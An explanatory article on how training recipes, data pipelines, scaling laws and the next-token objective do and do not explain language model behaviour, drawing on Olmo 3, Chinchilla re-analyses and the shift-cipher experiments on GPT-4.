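# How far training mathematics and data pipelines explain the behaviour of large language models

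## What do developers know about a language model when they have trained it?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models to write by repeatedly picking a next piece according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. The core of the program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the network predicts text well.

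Developers choose four things when they train a language model, and they can write all of them down. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's arithmetic operations. The data are the texts the network trains on. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, and the learning rule determines how the weights change, based on that objective. Together with settings such as the size of each change, these four make up the training recipe. The random seed is a separate number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

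Yet the same developers often cannot say why their model answers a question as it does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who compares the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works. Training theorists, data researchers, philosophers and the people who study the insides of networks disagree about how far the training mathematics and data explain a model's behaviour.

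Most companies keep large parts of their training recipes secret, so real figures have to come from an exception. A good one is *Olmo 3*, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions. Ai2 has newer open models, but its *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) covers only base models, which have not gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

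### Inside the network

Olmo 3 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the smaller Olmo 3, which has about seven billion weights, each token passes through 32 layers as a list of 4,096 numbers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

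Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, so they differ for every text, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a property of the text, such as formality, that the network represents in its activations. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step, such as retrieving a name from earlier in a sentence. Features and circuits form during training, without developers writing them into the network, and mechanistic interpretability is the research that looks for them afterwards. Anyone who has the weights can read every one of them and record every activation, but as Quanta Magazine points out, these numbers do not explain the model's behaviour, and they are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt.

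### The loss and the update

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the objective is to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the network does. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 1, the token adds nothing to the loss; the closer it was to 0, the more the token adds. The learning rule then changes the weights a little:

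$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_s)$$

The subscript $s$ is the step number. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, so subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. In practice, learning rules add refinements, such as a running average of past gradients, but the principle is the same.

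CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the loss with the words "to be or not to" and a network that wrongly predicts "the". Suppose the network has just two weights, which are the scores of the only two candidate words. "Be" has a score of 0 and "the" has 1.386, which makes their probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The true next word is "be", so the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The gradient for each score is the probability minus 1 for the right word and the probability itself for the wrong one, which gives −0.8 for "be" and 0.8 for "the". With a learning rate of 0.5, one update raises the score of "be" to 0.4 and lowers that of "the" to 0.986. The probability of "be" rises to 0.36, and the loss falls to 1.03.

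The seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 is trained the same way on a larger scale. Each step averages the loss over about 4.2 million tokens, and backpropagation works from the last layer to the first to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The learning rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then declines to a tenth of that. Pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.4 million steps. The loss contains no term for grammar, truth or politeness, so the network learns about them only where doing so makes the next token easier to predict.

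### A document's way into the training data

Suppose somebody has put advice on the web about writing a polite letter of complaint. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, copies the page, and the copy enters the Olmo 3 data pipeline. The table shows how web documents move through that pipeline, with figures from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Step | What drops out | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
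| Text extraction from crawls of 2013 to 2024 | Page formatting | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, excess symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.7 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-copies, such as pages with a different header | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Passages of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |
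| Selection by topic and quality | Mostly low-scoring pages | 3.15 billion |

Programs assess the page on complaints without a person reading it. One small program assigns the page to one of 24 topics. In a test on 20,000 documents, it matched the reference label 76% of the time. A second program, which the developers trained to tell question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, gives the page a quality score. A page therefore scores well if it is worded like a helpful answer. The pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic and can repeat the best pages up to seven times.

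The Olmo team chose how much of each topic to include by experiment. They trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture, fitted a statistical model to the results and took the mixture with the best predicted scores. That mixture was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% computer code, with mathematics and encyclopedias making up most of the rest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total size of the training data at 23.7 terabytes. The smaller Olmo model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they cannot hold a copy of all that data.

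Even the owners of this data therefore know it only in a limited sense. They know every rule and every total, and they can search for any sentence, but a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to read it all once.

The next stage, midtraining, uses another 100 billion tokens, chosen for mathematics, code, question answering and step-by-step reasoning. Other models generated much of this material. GPT-4o mini, for example, turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Midtraining accounts for under 2% of the tokens, but it raised the smaller model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A short extra stage then trains the model to handle long documents.

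### From text predictor to assistant

At this point the model continues text. If a user types a curt email and asks for a friendlier version, the model may write one, or it may continue with another request of the same kind. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, and for Olmo 3 this took three stages.

First, the model trains on example answers, about 2.3 million of them for the smaller "Think" model, the variant that writes out its reasoning. It still learns to predict the next token, but now in answers worth imitating. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of these answers, and their developers have not published all of their training data. Anyone can read all the answers in Olmo 3's record, but some of the reasons they came out as they did are not in it.

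The second stage trains the model on preferences. Many developers ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues didn't ask people. They took the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family. Training on the contrast between the two answers raised a development model's average test score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas training it only to imitate the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5. The preferred answers were the same both times, so a list of the training texts alone would not have shown whether the score would rise or fall.

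In the last stage the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. The training set has about 105,000 prompts, and for each one the model produces a group of answers. A program checks a mathematical result against the known solution, or runs code against tests. The learning rule works with the advantage of each answer,

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the number of answers in the group. If one answer out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the mean is 0.25. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, and the update makes the tokens of the first more probable and those of the others less so. A request to make a letter more polite has no answer key. For open-ended requests like that, another language model acts as judge and gives a score between 0 and 1.

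The written recipe is partly a record of what worked in experiments. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to run multiple experiments to find good settings because the theory of post-training is less developed. For the larger model's example-answer stage, they tried four learning rates. They also asked the candidate models informal questions before choosing, and the final version of that stage is a weighted average of two candidates.

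### Fixed, but not derivable

The recipe, the seed and the hardware together determine the final weights. The weights and the input, which includes any hidden instructions from the operator, determine the probabilities of the next token. Hardware matters because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in different orders, so training runs with the same recipe and seed can produce different weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor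 Core* (2026), a finished model can also give two different answers to the same question with the same seed, because a server handles requests in batches and the size of the batch changes the order of addition.

The difficulty of repeating a training run exactly looks like an engineering problem more than a limit on what anyone can know. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that careful control of seeds and settings already makes training repeatable on one platform and software version, though generally not across platforms. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion weights with a fixed order for every sum and for the data, and a random-number generator that gives the same values on every machine. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit.

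An auditor can confirm that a recipe produced a particular set of weights, but must still run the model to find out how it will complete a letter of complaint. A simple case from arithmetic is the rule that halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule fixes both figures, but hardly anyone could guess either from reading it. Deriving a behaviour here means getting from the recipe to the behaviour by reasoning that is shorter than the run itself. Some coarse results can be derived in roughly this way. For example, Ai2 forecast the average test score of its largest Olmicro model from the four smaller ones to within 0.3 points. Philosophers disagree about whether a complete calculation that nobody can take in as a whole counts as an explanation.

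Underdetermination is relative to what somebody knows. Let $K$ be a body of knowledge about a model's training, and $M(K)$ the set of all trained models compatible with $K$. A behaviour, such as shortening a letter when the user asks for a more formal one, is underdetermined by $K$ if some models in $M(K)$ show it and others do not. CSET describes a medical system that learned to predict disease from a hospital's watermark on its X-rays instead of from the patient's anatomy. If $K$ contains only the fact that a system did well on its training images, both ways of predicting are compatible with $K$. Adding the full training recipe to $K$ shrinks the set. Adding the seed and the exact arithmetic as well leaves a single model, so nothing about its probabilities is underdetermined, though they may be as hard to derive as before. A developer who cannot account for a behaviour may therefore lack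 a fact about the training, or may have all the facts and be unable to work out what follows from them.

### What outsiders do not know

People outside the companies that develop language models usually lack the facts about how the models were trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, 20 of which covered the data's sources, processing, size, languages and subjects. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered may explain part of the fall, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each dropped by 14 points or more. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, which leaves outsiders unsure whether a good test score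 reflects skill or memorised answers.

Developers who publish a model's weights may still disclose little about how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged only 30 points. Ai2 observes that researchers often get the final weights without the data, code or intermediate versions. They can then run the model on any input and examine its internals, but they cannot check which documents, example answers or rewards led to a particular behaviour. For a closed commercial model, they have neither the weights nor the data, and must rely on its answers and whatever the company publishes.

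## What can the mathematics of training predict?

Some researchers expect a compact mathematical theory to predict much about a network from its training recipe, without repeating the whole run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this view of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that calculates how forces move objects, because in training the gradient acts as a force that moves the weights. Researchers can record the weights and gradients, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. They want a theory that starts from the recipe and gives numerical predictions that experiments can refute. It would leave some things out, since a description of everything would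 be too detailed to be useful. They cite five lines of research as evidence that such a theory is emerging.

### Five lines of evidence

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. An ordinary network has a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without these steps it becomes a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. Such a network could never write a letter, but in 2014 Saxe and colleagues worked out its whole course of training. With suitable starting weights and data, training splits into separate patterns that link inputs to outputs, and the network learns each pattern independently. For two layers, the equation is

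$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $t$ is training time, $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data and $a$ is how much of it the network has learned. Learning is slow while $a$ is near zero, then speeds up, then stops at $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 3 by time 1.3, but needs until 3.5 for a pattern of strength 1. Ordinary networks often behave similarly and learn simple functions before complex ones.

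Other results come from studying a network with infinitely many units in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and apply it to a litre of air. At infinite width, training takes one of two forms. In "lazy" training, each weight hardly moves, but the tiny moves add up to a large change in the output, and the network forms no new features. In "rich" training, the weights move a lot and features do form. A multiplier on the network's output affects which happens, even at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three units. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. The multiplier therefore gives a good indication in advance of whether a network will form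 features, which can't be inferred from a falling loss.

A third group of results consists of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. One concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. When every update uses all the training data, sharpness usually climbs to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5 and the overshoots grow. The overshoots start to grow when the curvature passes 20, which is 2/0.1. In a real network, the growing oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and the curvature falls back. Theorists can explain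 this correction quantitatively, but they cannot yet explain why sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

The theory has also helped developers choose training settings. The best learning rate normally falls as a transformer gets wider, so a rate found on a small model is wrong for a large one, and searching at full size is expensive. A set of rules called μP, for maximal update parameterization, writes the rate as

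$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and derives the exponent $c$ from the requirement that features keep changing as the width goes to infinity. Similar rules set the size of the starting weights. Developers then only have to find $\eta_0$, which stays nearly the same at every width, and they can do that on a small model. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tuned the rate this way for models of up to 17 billion weights. The mathematics holds for infinite width, however, and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people use.

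Finally, Simon and colleagues cite behaviour that very different systems share. For example, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Researchers also report that differently trained networks have internal similarities. If the architecture matters so little, a theory may be able to ignore most of its details.

### A scaling law, worked through

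Scaling laws are the best-known predictions about language models. They relate the loss at the end of pretraining to the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

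$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast these two terms shrink, and $A$ and $B$ set their size. The published constants were $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

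Hoffmann and colleagues used the results to question how developers were allocating their compute. Gopher, a large model of the time, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights, on more than four times as much text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants as 1.8172, 482.01, 2085.43, 0.3478 and 0.3658, in the same order. The table applies both sets of constants to the two models.

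| Constants | Model | Weights | Tokens | $E$ | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

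With the 2022 constants, Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, so Gopher had too little training text for its size. Chinchilla did perform better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, more than seven points above Gopher.

Both sets of constants predict an advantage for Chinchilla, but the new ones reduce it from 0.057 to 0.026. Besiroglu and colleagues had no access to the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They traced the poor fit of the 2022 constants to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. The mistake mattered in practice because the 2022 constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per weight reaches a given loss with the least compute, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had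 used for Chinchilla. The new constants are still imprecise, because quite different combinations give similar predictions. The estimate for $B$, for example, is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

Researchers still use the formula but fit it again to their own training runs, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) does. Some also extend it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) keeps the five constants and adds three for text that the model sees repeatedly or in paraphrase. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which on one collection of runs reduced the error in extrapolating to larger models to about a third, though it was hardly better at the farthest extrapolation. Developers have also moved away from 20 tokens per weight, which minimises total compute only if the model is little used after training. A smaller model needs less compute each time it runs, so training it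 for longer can reduce the total. Llama 3 with eight billion weights trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and the smaller Olmo 3 on about 850.

### Where prediction weakens

The formula includes only model size and the amount of data, so it cannot help choose a learning rate or predict the loss of a badly tuned run, as *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compared the usual formula with one that includes batch size, the amount of text in each update, and found that the two agreed on the best model size only over a narrow range of computing budgets. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the usual formula generally fits poorly and has no theoretical basis, and recommends training a small neural network to predict the loss instead.

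A more basic limit is that the loss averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a passage that rewrites a message more politely, and the loss on those tokens falls by 1. The model then gives each correct token nearly three times its previous probability, but the average loss falls by only 0.0001. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for $E$ alone, which is 300 times as large. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss very accurately without showing whether the model has learned to rewrite messages politely.

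Theorists also don't know in general why the exponents have the values they do. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can robustly predict them in realistic settings from the data and architecture alone. They list several candidate explanations, including the geometry of the data and the way networks pack many features into few numbers. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived how the loss falls with width in a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and their curves closely matched results on real text. They still describe first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings.

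The best progress so far concerns the exponent for data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated it from two properties of the text. Tokens that stand far apart are less strongly related, and the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart fades roughly as $n^{-c}$. A sample of $D$ tokens also contains chance correlations of about $D^{-1/2}$, which hide any real ones that are weaker. A model can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about

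$$n^* = D^{1/(2c)}$$

Uncertainty about the next token also shrinks as a reader sees more of the preceding text. After $n$ tokens, the gap between this uncertainty and its minimum is roughly proportional to $n^{-h}$. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives an excess loss proportional to $D^{-h/(2c)}$.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $h$ = 0.325 and $c$ = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. At that rate, doubling the text lowers the excess loss by 12%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The team trained small transformers on different amounts of each text, and the results matched both predictions with no constants adjusted to fit the curves.

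That is a real derivation, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate $h$ with trained networks because there are too many possible long contexts to count. They checked that several architectures gave consistent values. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can exploit, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their tests reached a useful context of a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest current models accept more than 100,000. The theory covers only cases in which text is the bottleneck.

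### What theorists reply to sceptics

Sceptics object that competent people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the phenomena that most need explaining are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. They largely accept a second objection, that language models are far more complicated than anything the theory can handle. They write that building up to such models will take a long time, but that theories of small parts, such as μP, are already useful. A third objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead. They reply that it needs both, because a trained network reflects the structure of its data and the way it learned that structure.

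Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought human scientists were more likely to make the breakthroughs, with AI's help. They also argued that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

A further objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to explain the high-level behaviour that matters, such as a model's answers to its users. Simon and colleagues agree that high-level behaviour matters. They compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, and put a model's capabilities, personality and goals under psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics and lies farthest from psychology, with mechanistic interpretability in between. So even its advocates do not offer learning mechanics, on its own, as an explanation of why a model softened one sentence of an email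 but not the next.

### From the loss to test scores

Developers care less about the loss than about what a model can do, which they measure with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with known answers. A common way to predict a benchmark score is to predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this conversion follows a smooth curve, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On each of the other 28, scores either fell as the loss improved, rose and fell again, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

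The result could also depend on choices that look harmless, such as which held-out text is used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, changing that text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and three tasks showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose steadily with one group's models but went up and down with the other's. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing models, so both groups' models may share flaws, and they acknowledge that better methods could make scores more predictable.

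Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, had much more success by leaving out the loss. They trained 130 models and predicted the score on each benchmark directly from the amount of computation $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Each benchmark has its own $A$ and $\alpha$. When curves fitted to smaller runs were tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation, their predictions were off by an average of two percentage points over twelve benchmarks. The error was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

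The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to weights fixed for this test, tuned their models carefully, and left out scores close to guessing when they fitted the curves. Lourie and colleagues looked at many more tasks and at models from different datasets and set-ups. A company that has settled on a recipe and wants to predict how a somewhat larger version will score is in a similar position to Krajewski and colleagues. Ai2 was in that position when it forecast the average score of its largest Olmicro model. An outsider comparing models from different developers is closer to the position of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski's twelve benchmarks also all have answer keys, which a task like making an email friendlier does not.

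Some newer methods predict scores without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on published intermediate versions of other models to predict how scores change during training. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. This helps developers plan, but the network's own predictions need explaining, so the method does not better explain why scores rise.

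### Choosing data with small runs

Developers also use small models to decide which data to give a large one, as the Olmo team did with its models of 30 million weights. For this they need to rank the datasets correctly, not predict exact scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested the practice with 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from four million to one billion weights, and three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-weight model, judged by the average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing models of 150 million weights identified the better dataset about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. Eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

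The size of run needed to rank datasets varied widely between tasks. Very small runs were enough for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but for BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, only the billion-weight runs themselves did better than trivially. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers often helped. If a small model raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.4, it has learned something, but its accuracy has not changed. Magnusson and colleagues used such measures to rank datasets correctly more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU, with 0.01% of the large model's computation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy on single tasks fluctuates between saved versions of a model, and that measures based on probability generally give smoother trends.

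Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, raised a problem with the design of such tests. Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset at a given size, but a company tunes the settings of a large model to the data it has chosen. Wang and colleagues trained a model of 125 million weights on two versions of one dataset, the original and one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did so at a slightly higher rate.

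The learning rate can change which of two datasets lowers the loss on held-out text more in a single update. The update changes that loss by about $-\eta p + \eta^2 q/2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p$ measures how well the update lines up with the direction that lowers the loss, and $q$ measures the curvature along the update. If one dataset has $p = 1$ and $q = 8$, and another has $p = 0.8$ and $q = 2$, then at a learning rate of 0.01 the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07.

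Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the curvature has little effect. These models end up worse than they could be, but their results rank the datasets more accurately. Over 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models and individually tuned large ones was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much smaller ones, where 1 would mean the same order. They also proved that the method preserves the ranking in a simplified type of network, if the network is wide enough. Their large models had at most a billion weights, a seventh as many as the smaller Olmo 3, because each needed its own search for good settings. The project still took more than 20,000 training runs.

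## Which behaviours follow from training a model to predict text?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which mistakes the model will still make. Two groups of researchers have tried to predict particular mistakes from the training objective, without looking inside the network. One group predicted that models would do worse at simple letter puzzles when the right answer is an unusual sentence. The other proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must sometimes produce falsehoods, even if all its training data is true.

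### Reasoning from the training problem

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, describe the problem that a language model had to solve in training, and then ask what habits a good solution would bring with it when people use the model for something else. They call this the teleological approach, and took it from biology and cognitive science. A biologist might apply it to Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year and must find them months later. Knowing only this, the biologist would expect the bird to have a good memory for places. In experiments it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on hidden seeds.

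A language model must use the means available to a neural network to predict each word of internet text from the words before it, which is called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues leave out post-training because pretraining is much longer and, they suspect, shapes the model more.

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions. First, a model should do better at tasks that are common in its training text than at rare tasks of the same difficulty, because it gets more practice at them. Second, it should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has a mechanical rule that makes probability irrelevant. Third, the probability of the input should matter less than that of the answer. A model may handle an unusual input badly because such inputs were rare in its training text, but the probability of the answer affects its output whenever it is uncertain. All three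 predictions are about which tasks, or versions of a task, will be harder for a model, not about whether it can do them.

### Bayes' rule and a simple cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". A model that decodes such a message has to find the most probable output for the given input. By Bayes' rule,

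$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\;P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so only the two factors in the numerator affect the choice. The likelihood, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, is the probability of the coded message if that output is the right one. The prior, $P(\text{output})$, is the probability of the output before anyone looks at the coded message.

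For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the prior makes no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose that after "of their" a model gives "own" a prior of 0.5 and "owl" a prior of 0.0001. Suppose also that it has learned the cipher imperfectly, and gives the coded word "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 for "owl" and 0.02 for "own". Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", so the wrong word comes out more than 100 times as probable as the right one. Even a likelihood of 0.0002 for "own" would be enough to put it ahead. If the coded word had been "bja", which stands for "own", the same model would almost always have decoded it correctly.

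GPT-4 wrote "own" in this sentence. McCoy and colleagues made one-word changes like this to a set of ordinary sentences, and both models they tested restored the original sentence more often than they gave the correct answer.

The formula also covers a model that has hardly learned the cipher. The likelihood is then much the same for every sentence, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4 often answered with famous sayings unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

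### The experiments on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their high-probability set was 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. To make the medium-probability set, they had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in each of those sentences to make the low-probability set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Every prompt included the size of the shift and an example.

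With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly but only 13% of the low-probability ones. The choice of shift mattered even more. The three most common shifts in C4, a public collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on every other shift. It decoded 76% of messages with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2, although the smaller shift requires less counting.

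The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of the other tasks.

| What differs | Task | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the task | Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Frequency of the task | Make an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Frequency of the task | Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
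| Very little | Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |
| Probability of the answer | Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Probability of the answer | Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 2% |

The number-sorting task helps to rule out the possibility that reverse order is simply harder, whatever the training text contains. Web text mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, but alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. GPT-4 had trouble only with the second pair.

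The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in the cipher and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

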